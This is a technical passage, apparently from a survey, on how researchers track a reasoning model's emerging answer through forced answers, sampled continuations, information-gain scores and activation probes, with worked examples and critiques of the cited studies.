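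Other measures describe how far the distribution moves. Suppose there are two answers, and A's share goes from .6 to .9, then to .3, then to 0. The total movement is .3 + .6 + .3 = 1.2, but the start and end are .6 apart. The directness of the path is the distance between start and end divided by the total movement, which is .6 / 1.2 = 0.5 here and would be 1 if the path never turned back.

The team split the variation in each of seven such measures into differences between models, differences between tasks, the interaction of the two, and differences between traces from the same model on the same task. The last component was the largest for every measure. For the effective number of competing answers, its standard deviation was 1.09 out of a total of 1.34, or about two thirds of the variance. The team takes this as evidence that a model has no single characteristic way of reasoning about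 a task.

That conclusion may be too strong. With one trace per question, the same component includes differences in difficulty between questions. It also includes sampling noise, which is considerable with 16 continuations. If the true shares of two answers are .55 and .45, the less common answer will lead in about 26% of samples of that size, and the two will tie in another 18%. Moving into or out of a tie counts as a switch between leading answers, so some of the recorded switches are probably noise.

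Instruction tuning was associated with fewer competing answers, fewer switches and higher accuracy. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, increased the number of competing answers. The team acknowledge that the comparisons between models don't isolate a cause.

### Taking the most frequent answer

If continuations from one trace disagree, their most common answer may be better than the trace's own. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, tested this with seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They generated one trace per problem with greedy decoding and split it at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". They then had the model finish its reasoning once from the end of each piece. In one case the original trace ended in 50, but the most common answer was 96, which was correct.

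Using the most frequent answer raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and up to 10 on AIME 2025. In a few cases it lowered accuracy, by up to 6.7 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. Answers also varied more on problems the model got wrong, so disagreement among them is a useful warning of an error.

The martingale property suggests that the gains come from pooling several answers, rather than from restarting partway through a trace. If a trace is sampled normally, a continuation from any of its prefixes is, on average over traces, exactly as likely to be correct as a new attempt. Hammoud and colleagues compare their method with the single original answer. A majority vote over equally many new traces might do just as well or better, since those traces wouldn't share a beginning.

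Some of the gains may come from extra room to reason, because the team allowed 8,192 new tokens per run. A continuation starting 5,000 tokens into a trace could go well past the point where the original had to stop. Continuing greedily from part of a greedy trace should also, in principle, reproduce the original trace, so the variation among greedy continuations must come from something else, such as the formatting of the prefix, small numerical differences or the extra tokens.

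### Objections to forced answering

The suffix used to force an answer may create that answer instead of revealing it. Using the same suffix at every step only partly solves this, since the suffix may have more influence early in the trace, before it contains a conclusion.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the forcing text by cutting traces at 160 points and leaving it out. In 69% of cases, the model then gave no answer. In the rest, the forced and unforced answers were either both correct or both incorrect 85.7% of the time. Sampling the forced answer instead of decoding it greedily changed accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They conclude that the forcing text matters little, which is reasonable for prefixes where the model was ready to answer, but in most cases there was no unforced answer to compare.

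A trace cut off mid-argument is also unlike the text that normally precedes a model's answer. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers became more accurate relative to probes as models got larger, and suggest that this unfamiliarity may be part of the reason. If so, a small model's poor forced answer could result from the unfamiliar prompt rather than missing information. Scalena and colleagues argue that cutting a trace is cleaner than editing its steps, because the result of an edit depends on how the model interprets the altered text. Sampling continuations avoids the problem if the model wrote the prefix itself, because it then continues generating as usual.

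The model may also work out the answer during the few extra passes that the suffix allows. In the arithmetic example, it can add 408 and 247 while answering at step 2, before the trace contains the sum. This is a problem if the researcher wants to know whether the model had already reached the answer, but not if the question is whether the text so far is enough for the model to answer correctly. Reading the probabilities of the first answer token limits this extra computation, while letting the model write dozens of tokens allows more of it.

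Finally, a step may affect the answer only through the later steps it leads to. Bogdan and colleagues point out that a sentence necessary for the answer may come late in the trace. Until the model writes it, forced answers stay poor, so the earlier sentences that set it up seem to have no effect. To compare the methods, they measured how much each sentence shifted the distribution of forced answers and the distribution of answers from continuations. For the continuations, they compared runs that contained the sentence with runs where the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point.

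Forced answers gave the highest scores to sentences that carry out calculations. Continuations gave higher scores to sentences that make a plan or express doubt, such as when the model backtracks from an earlier step. This makes sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. The calculation is still necessary, but its outcome is already fairly predictable by the time the model writes it.

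This limits how well forced answers measure a step's importance, but they can still show what the model could answer at that point. Continuations can also mislead. *Thought Branches* (2025) shows that a model often brings back the content of a removed sentence later in the trace. The answer then stays the same, and the sentence looks unimportant even if the model needs its content. The paper proposes counting only continuations in which that content never reappears.

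### What each method costs

Take a trace of 200 steps with 30 tokens each, about the average sentence length in the traces that Bogdan's team studied. The trace has 6,000 tokens. Assume a suffix of ten tokens, an answer of five, and continuations that are as long as the part of the trace they replace. With the text so far in the cache, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Runs | Additional tokens |
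|---|---|---|
| Forced answer at each of 201 prefixes | 201 | 201 × 15 = 3,015 |
| One continuation from each unfinished prefix | 200 | 30 × (200 + 199 + … + 1) = 603,000 |
| 16 continuations from each | 3,200 | 9.6 million |
| 100 continuations from each | 20,000 | 60.3 million |
| 16 continuations from every tenth prefix | 320 | 1.0 million |

With 100 continuations per prefix, sampling takes 20,000 times as many tokens as forced answering. Doubling the length of the trace doubles the tokens needed for forced answers and quadruples those needed for continuations. Using fewer continuations makes the estimate less precise. If the true share of continuations that reach a given answer is .6, the standard error is about .12 with 16 continuations and .05 with 100. Boppana and colleagues consider a thorough analysis of this kind to require too much compute to be practical for models with hundreds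 of billions of parameters.

Zhou and colleagues reduced computation by forcing answers at regular intervals and sampling continuations only at selected points among these. This works well for checking whether a model keeps an answer it already has. It could miss a step like the mistaken 17 × 24 = 418, where the forced answer barely changes although most continuations now lead to the wrong result.

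## How much does each step contribute to the answer?

An answer trajectory gives a set of probabilities after every step, so comparing the sets before and after a step shows how that step changed them. Researchers turn this difference into a score for the step, which they usually call information gain. They use that name for several different quantities, and the same step can count as helpful by one but not by another.

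### Four ways to score a step

Let Pₖ(a) be the probability of answer a after step k. We can estimate it from forced answers or from continuations, and any score computed from it has the weaknesses of the method used.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers:

Hₖ = −Σ Pₖ(a) × log₂ Pₖ(a)

With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when each has 0.25. The fall in entropy at step k is Hₖ₋₁ − Hₖ.

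To see whether a step moved the model towards a particular answer, researchers compare that answer's log-probability before and after. For the final answer y, the gain is

log₂ Pₖ(y) − log₂ Pₖ₋₁(y) = log₂ [Pₖ(y) / Pₖ₋₁(y)]

A gain of 1 bit means the probability doubled, and a gain of −1 bit means it halved. Replacing y with the correct answer gives the gain for that answer, which is the same number if the model's final answer is correct.

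A distance measures how far the whole distribution moved, in any direction. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

½ × Σ |Pₖ(a) − Pₖ₋₁(a)|

In the invented six-step example, the forced answers favoured A at first (.40, against .30 for B) and ended with B at .95. The scores are:

| Step | Fall in entropy (bits) | Gain for B (bits) | Gain for A (bits) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
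| 1 | 0.21 | −0.26 | +0.46 | .15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | +1.00 | −0.65 | .25 |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.74 | +0.78 | .25 |
| 4 | 0.71 | +1.55 | −2.91 | .58 |
| 5 | 0.22 | +0.08 | −1.00 | .05 |
| 6 | 0.11 | +0.03 | −0.42 | .02 |
| Total | 1.49 | +1.66 | −3.74 | 1.30 |

At step 1 entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.63 bits as the probability of A rises, but the probability of B, the model's eventual answer, drops from .30 to .25. Entropy can fall when probability concentrates on any answer, including a wrong one, so a fall isn't necessarily progress toward the eventual answer. Entropy is also sensitive to changes in small probabilities. It falls slightly more at step 5 than at step 1, mostly because the probabilities of A and D, which were already low, halve again.

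Over the whole trace, B gains 1.66 bits, 1.55 of them at step 4. Step 2 also gains a full bit, but step 3 loses most of it, so step 4's 93% share of the total is not a reliable measure of its contribution. The total depends only on B's first and last probabilities, and always equals log₂(.95 / .30). Log-probability gain also treats a rise from .01 to .02 the same as a rise from .50 to 1.00, since both are one bit.

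The gain for the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning led the model to the correct answer or to a mistake. If A is correct, the trace gains 1.66 bits on the model's final answer but loses 3.74 bits on the correct one. The distance measures the size of a change but not its direction, so steps 2 and 3 both score .25 although one moves towards B and the other away from it.

All of these scores can undervalue exploration. Suppose the model assumes in step 3 that A is right, to test it, and finds a contradiction in step 4. Step 3 then scores −0.74 for B and step 4 scores +1.55, even though step 4 depended on step 3. The credit goes to the step where the conclusion becomes readable. Bogdan and colleagues saw the same effect when they found that forced answers favour calculations over plans.

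"Information gain" can mean different things in different papers. *IG-Search* (2026), which trains models to use a search engine, notes that its "information gain" is a ratio of likelihoods for the correct answer, not the information-theoretic quantity of that name. *ETR* (2026) tracks the entropy of the next token rather than the entropy of the answer. A model can be certain of its answer and still have several ways to begin the next sentence, so next-token entropy may be high even when answer entropy is near zero.

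### Scoring steps with a second model

Early work on step scores evaluated the written chain but didn't test what the model that wrote it would have answered midway. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) aimed to judge reasoning without comparing it to a human-written solution. It used versions of T5-large, a small language model, to measure the log-probability of the chain's final answer before and after adding each step. The difference is the step's information gain, and the chain's score is the lowest gain among its steps.

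To test this, they inserted faults into chains of science reasoning and measured how well the score separated faulty chains from intact ones, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation. The score reached .67 for irrelevant sentences and .68 for paraphrases of earlier steps, compared with .54 and .64 for the best existing measures. For verbatim repetition it reached .66, while an existing measure reached .83. These chains are far shorter than current reasoning traces.

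Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, instead score each step by how much it helps predict the correct answer. They train a separate language model, the supervisor, to predict that answer from each prefix of the reasoning. If the supervisor's prediction error falls after a step, the step contained useful information. The score measures how useful the text is to a separate model trained on such problems. The model that wrote the text may have been able to give the correct answer much earlier, or may still be unable to give it.

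They compare their method with two others that look for faulty steps. An outcome reward model is a classifier that estimates from a prefix whether the trace will end correctly. Math-Shepherd continues the trace several times from each prefix and estimates the correct answer's share of the continuation distribution from the fraction of runs that reach it. With either method, a sharp drop in the estimate after a step suggests that the step is wrong.

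Both methods forecast the outcome, so they can fail to locate an error that is predictable before it happens. In one synthetic test, a simulated model applied five operations to a list of numbers and got the third wrong exactly when the result of the second fell in a certain set. The second result therefore determined the outcome, and the outcome reward model attributed the error to the second operation, although it was correct. Math-Shepherd couldn't locate the error because every continuation failed on these inputs, whichever step it started from. The supervisor's information gain dropped at the third operation, where the error occurred.

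A test with real arithmetic had a similar problem. The open-weight model Llama-3-8B received two numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y.

| Step | Model's accuracy | Information gain | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 80% | .67 | .24 | .068 |
| 2y | 98% | .24 | .24 | .059 |
| 3x + 2y | 42% | .027 | .24 | .0007 |

The model failed mostly when one number was large and the other small. The outcome reward model could predict these failures from the question, so its estimate never changed. Information gain was lowest at the addition, where most errors occurred. But it was also much lower for 2y than for 3x, even though the model got 2y right more often. This is probably because doubling is easier, so the supervisor relied less on being given that step. A low gain can mean that a step is wrong, or that the supervisor could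 have done it without being given the result.

Ton's team also classified individual steps as right or wrong. The table gives the accuracy, followed by the share of correct steps that the method wrongly flagged:

| Test | Information gain | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic operations, predictable error | 96%, 6% | 77%, 54% | 60%, 100% |
| Arithmetic | 76%, 2% | 51%, 7% | 53%, 86% |
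| GSM8K, multiplication always wrong | 72%, 62% | 58%, 100% | not tested |
| PRM800K | 74%, 37% | 69%, 18% | not tested |

On GSM8K, the team had GPT-4 write solutions in which every multiplication was wrong, then selected solutions so that subtraction appeared only alongside multiplication. The outcome reward model wrongly treated subtraction as an error too (.013, against .024 for multiplication), while information gain separated the two (1.06 for subtraction, .026 for multiplication). The team designed this selection to expose the outcome reward model's weakness, and even here information gain flagged 62% of the correct steps as errors.

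PRM800K, the most realistic of the four datasets, contains solutions to competition maths problems in which people labelled each step. The average gain was .168 for steps they labelled good, −.011 for neutral steps and .058 for wrong ones. Good steps scored highest, as they should, but wrong steps scored higher than neutral ones. The outcome reward model raised half as many false alarms but missed far more errors.

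### Can a step carry negative information?

Let Y be the correct answer and Xⱼ the text up to step j. Ton and colleagues prove that

E[log p(Y | Xⱼ)] − E[log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁)] = I(Y; Xⱼ | Xⱼ₋₁) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning Xⱼ when Xⱼ₋₁ is already known. The proof requires Xⱼ to contain everything in Xⱼ₋₁, which holds if each prefix includes the whole earlier text. Then p(Y | Xⱼ) equals p(Y | Xⱼ, Xⱼ₋₁), so the average of log[p(Y | Xⱼ) / p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁)] is the conditional mutual information by definition. It can't be negative, because someone who knows the true probabilities never predicts worse on average with more text.

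The same result holds for the final answer if the probabilities come from the true continuation distribution. In the two-branch example from the previous section, 60% of continuations end in A, and the next step changes this to 90% or 30% with equal chance. Suppose that B is the only other answer. The gain for each trace's own final answer is then:

| Branch and final answer | Share of traces | Gain (bits) |
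|---|---|---|
| First branch, A (.6 to .9) | 45% | +0.58 |
| First branch, B (.4 to .1) | 5% | −2.00 |
| Second branch, A (.6 to .3) | 15% | −1.00 |
| Second branch, B (.4 to .7) | 35% | +0.81 |

The gain averages about +0.30 bits, the same as the average fall in entropy. It is negative in a fifth of the traces, those that ended in the answer their branch had made less likely. A step that is informative on average can therefore still have a negative score in a single trace.

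The average information gain from a step can be negative when it is measured with forced answers, because the forced probability of an answer isn't the probability that the model will eventually give it. If opening a new line of reasoning always lowers the forced probability of the final answer from .50 to .40, the average gain is log₂(.40 / .50) = −0.32 bits. The martingale property rules out a negative average for true continuation probabilities.

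Average gain over selected steps or traces can also be negative. In the synthetic test, Ton's team plotted only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the gain at the faulty step was below zero. A supervisor model that usually sees correct steps will treat a wrong result as correct and assign less probability to the right answer.

Read literally, the proposition implies that every step's gain would be zero for a question like 17 × 24 + 19 × 13, because it has only one correct answer and an ideal predictor could predict it before the first step. Positive gains appear in practice because the supervisor can't do the whole calculation at once. Prasad and colleagues account for this with a version of information theory in which the amount of information depends on the family of models that has to extract it. A stronger supervisor may therefore gain less information from the same step.

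Ton's team need further assumptions to link zero gain to errors. They assume that a solution is a chain of basic operations, that the model can perform only combinations of operations it learned in training, and that the result of a wrong operation gives no information about the result of the right one. Under these assumptions, no step adds information once the model reaches a necessary operation it can't perform. The last assumption is often false. A model that writes 418 instead of 408 is still close to the right answer, and such partial information may explain why wrong steps in PRM800K had a positive average gain.

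When a trace explores and backtracks, they argue, the gain from a detour is zero or negative, and gains become positive again once the model returns to a productive path. In their formal version, the model returns to exactly the state it left, but in a real trace the detour remains in the text and may have ruled out an option.

### Using the model's own probabilities

*Think or Not?* (2025) dispenses with the supervisor. It uses forced answers from the reasoning model itself, one after each paragraph of a trace, and reports the fall in entropy and a "targeted" gain for the correct answer. As printed, the formula for the targeted gain is

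log [P(correct answer before the step) / P(correct answer after the step)]

which is negative when confidence in the correct answer rises. At step 4 of the invented example, if B is correct, it gives −1.55 bits where the definition above gives +1.55. The paper's curves show the probability of the correct answer directly, so the sign doesn't affect them.

The curves are for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and differ by task:

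- On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, entropy falls quickly near the start. A mode that tells the model to answer without deep thinking gives higher final confidence than full reasoning.
- On MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories), traces that end correctly separate smoothly from those that end wrongly.
- On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, entropy first rises and then falls.

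Before any reasoning, the model already had lower entropy and higher confidence in the correct answer on questions it would eventually get right, most clearly on CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. The paper calls this an initial intuition, but it could also mean that these questions were easier.

The early rise in entropy on ProntoQA shows why a step with a negative score isn't necessarily a bad one. If a model starts out giving "true" too high a probability, a step that lowers that probability raises entropy but still helps. *Think or Not?* similarly suggests that early steps reduce overconfidence before the model settles on an answer.

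Such curves can look smooth even when the individual traces change abruptly, because they average over many traces of different lengths, stretched to a common scale. If every trace jumped to its answer in a single step, but at a different place each time, the average would still rise gradually.

The paper also finds that the gain per step shrinks as reasoning goes on, and it proposes a stopping rule based on entropy. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because the entropy over four answer options starts at 2 bits at most. Over 144 steps, the average fall can't exceed 0.014 bits per step, however useful the steps are.

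### When falling entropy means progress

A model's entropy depends only on its own probabilities, so nothing guarantees that a fall brings it closer to the truth. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, prove that entropy can fall while the average gain for the correct answer is zero or negative. Suppose that two answers have .5 each, and that the next step raises one of them to .9. If the favoured answer is correct only half the time, entropy always falls, from 1 bit to 0.47, but the average gain for the correct answer is

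½ × log₂(.9 / .5) + ½ × log₂(.1 / .5) = ½ × 0.85 − ½ × 2.32 = −0.74 bits

If the favoured answer were correct 90% of the time, as the model's confidence implies, the average would be +0.53 bits, equal to the fall in entropy. The actual average differs because the model is overconfident. The assumption in the paper's title is that steps that lower entropy also raise the log-probability of the correct answer on average.

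Testing this at every step would take too much compute, so the team sampled continuations at intervals and calculated a correlation within each trace. It is positive when entropy and the surprise at the correct answer, −log P(correct answer), fall together. These are the averages for seven of the sixteen models:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | ARC (science questions) | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
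| Gemma-2-9B | base | −.30 | −.10 | −.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruction-tuned | .64 | .79 | .51 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | base | −.32 | −.03 | −.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | .76 | .71 | .49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | base | .78 | .70 | .29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | .87 | .85 | .73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | tuned for reasoning | .80 | .78 | −.77 |

In two of the three base models, which have learned only to predict text, the probability of the correct answer tended to fall as certainty grew. Instruction tuning reversed this. The team conclude that training on correct solutions aligns certainty with correctness, but the Qwen base model already had a strong correlation between the two before instruction tuning. Higher accuracy may also explain part of the change, since a trace that becomes confident in a correct answer will almost automatically produce a positive correlation.

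The distilled DeepSeek model specialises in reasoning, yet its value of −.77 is the lowest in the study. The team attribute weak results on MATH to problems that exceed a model's ability. The limit on how much each model could write may also have mattered, because reasoning models tend to need long traces. Either way, a fall in entropy can't be used to measure progress until someone has checked that the two go together for that model and that kind of problem.

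### Predicting whether the answer is right

A whole trajectory may predict correctness better than any single step. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly the model favoured its final answer throughout its reasoning. After each step, it appends "Final Answer:" to force an answer and applies softmax to the option letters alone. The method requires no training or answer key.

Their simplest score is the average probability of the final answer over all steps. For B in the invented example it is

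(.25 + .50 + .30 + .88 + .93 + .95) / 6 = .635

A weighted average gives the probability at step i of T a weight of e^(β × i / T), so later steps count more. With β = 5, the score for B rises to .89. Another version averages a measure of the gap between the two leading options. Chain-of-Probe's score is similar to the simple average but adds a term for the rise in confidence.

Yu's team compared these scores on two 2024 chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives each score's AUROC, which is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50. Each cell shows Qwen first and Llama second.

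| Benchmark | Token probabilities in the output | Share of steps where the final answer leads | Average probability | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53, 49 | 71, 78 | 75, 82 | 76, 82 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56, 49 | 73, 77 | 76, 81 | 77, 82 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 55, 54 | 79, 87 | 84, 92 | 84, 92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59, 48 | 65, 85 | 78, 89 | 78, 89 |

A model's forced answers during its reasoning are much more useful for predicting whether its final answer is right than its confidence in the text it writes, which is almost uninformative. Using the probabilities of the forced answers works better than counting only which answer leads, but the results were mixed on a measure that focuses on detecting wrong answers. On that measure, the simple count did better for both models on Belebele.

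Weighting later steps more heavily improved on the plain average by less than one point. In another test, on Llama, results improved as β increased and levelled off at around 5 to 10. Traces in this study usually had fewer than ten steps. With five steps and β = 10, the last step receives about 86% of the weight. Much of the signal may therefore come from the final forced answer, but the study's baselines don't include that answer's probability on its own. It is also unclear how well the scores would work on traces of thousands of tokens, where a long run of near-certain answers at the end could dominate any average.

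### Rewarding informative steps

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct final answer, which doesn't show which steps helped. Several groups have therefore used information gain as a training reward. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses gains for the correct answer to divide a length penalty among the steps.

A reward creates an incentive that a measurement doesn't. If every positive gain earned credit, a model could lower its confidence in the correct answer and then collect the reward for raising it again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prevent this by rewarding only new highs. With ℓₖ for the log-probability of the correct answer after step k, averaged over the answer's tokens, the reward for a step is

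gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

Suppose B is correct in the invented example. The positive gains in the earlier table add up to 2.66 bits, which counts the recovery after step 3 in full. Under the new rule, step 2 is credited with only 0.74 bits, because its gain first has to make up the loss at step 1. Step 4 is credited with 0.82 for the rise from .50 to .88, and the last two steps with 0.11 together. The total is 1.66 bits. In general, the total equals the highest ℓ reached minus the value at the start.

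The team combined this reward with the usual ones for correctness and format, and also trained the model on its own correct traces. They compared this method with GRPO, a standard method that samples several traces per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.2% on GSM8K, from 58.0% to 60.5% on MATH, and by 11 points on each of two science sets. When the team trained on a broad mixture of data and tested on other datasets, average accuracy on text tasks was 65.1%, compared with 63.9% for training on correctness alone. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5%, compared with 70.8%. All results are from single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

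The step reward did worse without the reward for correctness, with the 3-billion-parameter model averaging 63.0%, lower than with ordinary training. An invalid step can also earn credit if it makes the correct answer more likely.

The results also don't show that crediting individual steps improves accuracy. By default, the method adds up the step rewards and applies the total to the whole reasoning trace. Every trace on a question has the same starting value, so this favors traces that at some point made the correct answer most predictable. Distributing the same total among individual steps gave an average accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 64.9% for an otherwise identical version that didn't.

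## Can a probe read the coming answer from the model's activations?

A forced answer may partly reflect the text used to force it. A probe avoids this problem because it only reads activations the model has already computed. But a probe has to be trained, and it will use any information in the activations that helped predict the answer in its training examples, whether or not the model uses that information.

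### Building a probe

For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is:

1. Let the model answer many questions, and save the activations at one layer for every token.
2. Label each trace with the model's final answer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Test it on new questions.

A probe must be tested on questions that were not used to train it. Activations from the same trace resemble each other, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can do well by identifying the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore splits its data by question, so that no trace appears in both sets.

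The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which reads the activation h of a single token. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes it as

P = softmax(W h + b)

where W contains one row of weights for each possible answer and b contains one extra number for each. With four options and activations of 2,560 numbers, the probe has 4 × 2,560 + 4 = 10,244 adjustable numbers. Training chooses them to minimise the average of −log P(final answer).

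A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so if it works, the information must be in the activation in a form that is easy to extract. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

An attention probe reads all the tokens of a prefix and learns which ones to weight. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used one for yes-or-no labels. With several possible answers, the formulas become

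αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

score(a) = Σₜ αₜ × (vₐ · hₜ)

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vector q determines how much weight αₜ each token gets, and vₐ measures the evidence for answer a at that token. Training adjusts both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prefix has three tokens and only the second contains evidence for B:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
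| q · h | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight α | .11 | .79 | .11 |
| Evidence for B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the evidence for A, C and D is 0 everywhere, B gets a score of 2.36 and a probability of .78. A linear probe on the last token would find no evidence and give each option .25. Averaging the three tokens equally would give B .48, but in a trace of thousands of tokens, averaging would shrink the evidence to almost zero.

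An attention probe also takes little compute to run while the model is writing. The numerator and denominator of its weighted average are both sums over tokens, so each new token adds one term to each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that the whole average therefore doesn't have to be recomputed.

### Training on random prefixes

A probe trained only on complete traces can learn to rely on activations near the end, where the model usually states its answer. It would then be unreliable on a prefix that stops earlier. Boppana and colleagues therefore trained their attention probes on prefixes cut at random points, each labelled with the model's eventual answer. This trains the probes to use evidence that is available at many different prefix lengths.

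The choice of label also affects what the probe measures. Suppose 80% of the traces that pass through a certain kind of prefix end in B, although the model would say A if forced to answer there. If the probe is trained to predict the final answer, its training loss is lowest when it gives B a probability of .80. An ideal probe would therefore estimate the continuation distribution rather than the forced-answer distribution. A real probe averages over all the prefixes it can't tell apart. When a probe and a forced answer disagree, both may be right, because they measure different distributions.

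An attention probe can also keep relying on an old token after the reasoning has moved on. Scalena and colleagues limit their probe to the most recent sentences for a related reason, arguing that pooling over the whole prefix mixes early and late reasoning and makes the result depend on position. Their probe also has a different target: at the end of each sentence, it predicts whether the model would currently give no answer, an intermediate answer or its final one.

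### How well attention probes work

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and tested them on 528 held-out questions. They trained one probe per layer for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They averaged accuracy over all positions in each response, then over questions.

The best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy. The best linear probe reached 31.9%, barely above the chance level of about 28%, and did slightly better only near the end of the trace. The proposed explanation is that a single token taken from anywhere in a long trace seldom encodes the answer, while an attention probe can draw on earlier tokens that do.

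The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the linear probe, which used the training settings that worked best for the attention probe. These settings matter a lot, since the attention probe's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% in the search that produced them. Still, tuning alone seems unlikely to close a gap of 56 percentage points. It would also have been useful to test a linear probe on activations averaged over all tokens, one of the standard designs that *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) lists. That would show how much of the gain comes from learning which tokens to weight and how much from seeing more than one.

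The 88% is an average over early and late positions, including those where the text already states the answer, so it doesn't show how early a probe can read the answer.

In DeepSeek-R1, probes could read the answer from about layer 20 to layer 60. In gpt-oss-120b, they could read it in roughly the last two-thirds of the layers, and to some extent in the first few. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found that the best layers for predicting the final answer were between the middle and the end of the model. It used layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another.

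Attention probes failed on DeepSeek-R1's early layers, which helps answer the objection that the probes might work out the answer themselves. Activations in those layers mostly reflect the words of the text, so a probe that could solve the questions from the words should have succeeded there too. This argument is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, where probes on the first few layers had some success.

Boppana's team respond to the same objection differently, by training an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, about chance, and they conclude that their normal probe reads out the answer instead of computing it. But a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions however much it could compute, because random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the test does little more than confirm the chance level.

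They also trained probes on smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's output. Accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed at most layers but worked well at a few. The team suspect that the probes' training was unstable. If so, a probe's failure at one layer is poor evidence that the answer is missing there.

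### Transfer and calibration

The team then applied the MMLU probes to 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions changed these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The probes were less accurate on GPQA than on MMLU, but poor transfer may not be the reason. The model may settle on its answer later on harder questions, in which case no probe could predict it well from the early part of a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40% of the time at the start of GPQA traces. But for gpt-oss-120b, the forced answer was right more often when the two disagreed, which the team think may be due to poor transfer.

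On MMLU, the better method depended on the model. When the forced answer and the probe disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's traces, the forced answer matched the final answer more often, though this advantage shrank later on. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe did better.

A probe is well calibrated if about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. DeepSeek-R1's probes were close to this on both benchmarks. The gpt-oss-120b probe was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA. Calibration matters when researchers use a confidence threshold to decide whether a model has its answer or could stop reasoning.

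A probe can be well calibrated without being informative. If a model's answers are spread evenly over four letters, a probe that always gives each letter a probability of .25 is perfectly calibrated. A calibration curve that combines early and late prefixes can also hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence at the start and underconfidence at the end.

### Linear probes at a fixed position

Linear probes failed on arbitrary tokens of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but they can work very well when the token always plays the same role. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, studied short synthetic problems such as

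A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The model wrote out the steps and then the answer. All problems of a given type had the same layout, with different letters and numbers. The team trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. They used 10,000 problems of each type for training and tested on 2,000 more. They counted a value as readable from the first position at which some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

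These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on two types of problem:

| Problem | Value | Additions needed | Best accuracy before the trace | First readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 99.7% | In the question |
| | A | 2 | 54.7% | During the trace |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 99.8% | In the question |
| | B | 2 | 49.0% | During the trace |
| | A | 3 | 25.1% | During the trace |

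The model had worked out single additions before it began writing, but the probe could read the results of longer calculations only after it had started writing. In the first problem, the probe could read the value of A just after the model wrote "B = 5", two equations before it wrote "A = 6". Most of the other models gave similar results.

This conclusion depends on the 90% threshold. Before the trace, the probe predicted A with 54.7% accuracy, although there are ten possible digits. With a 50% threshold, A would count as readable before any reasoning. The activations apparently contained some information about A without determining it.

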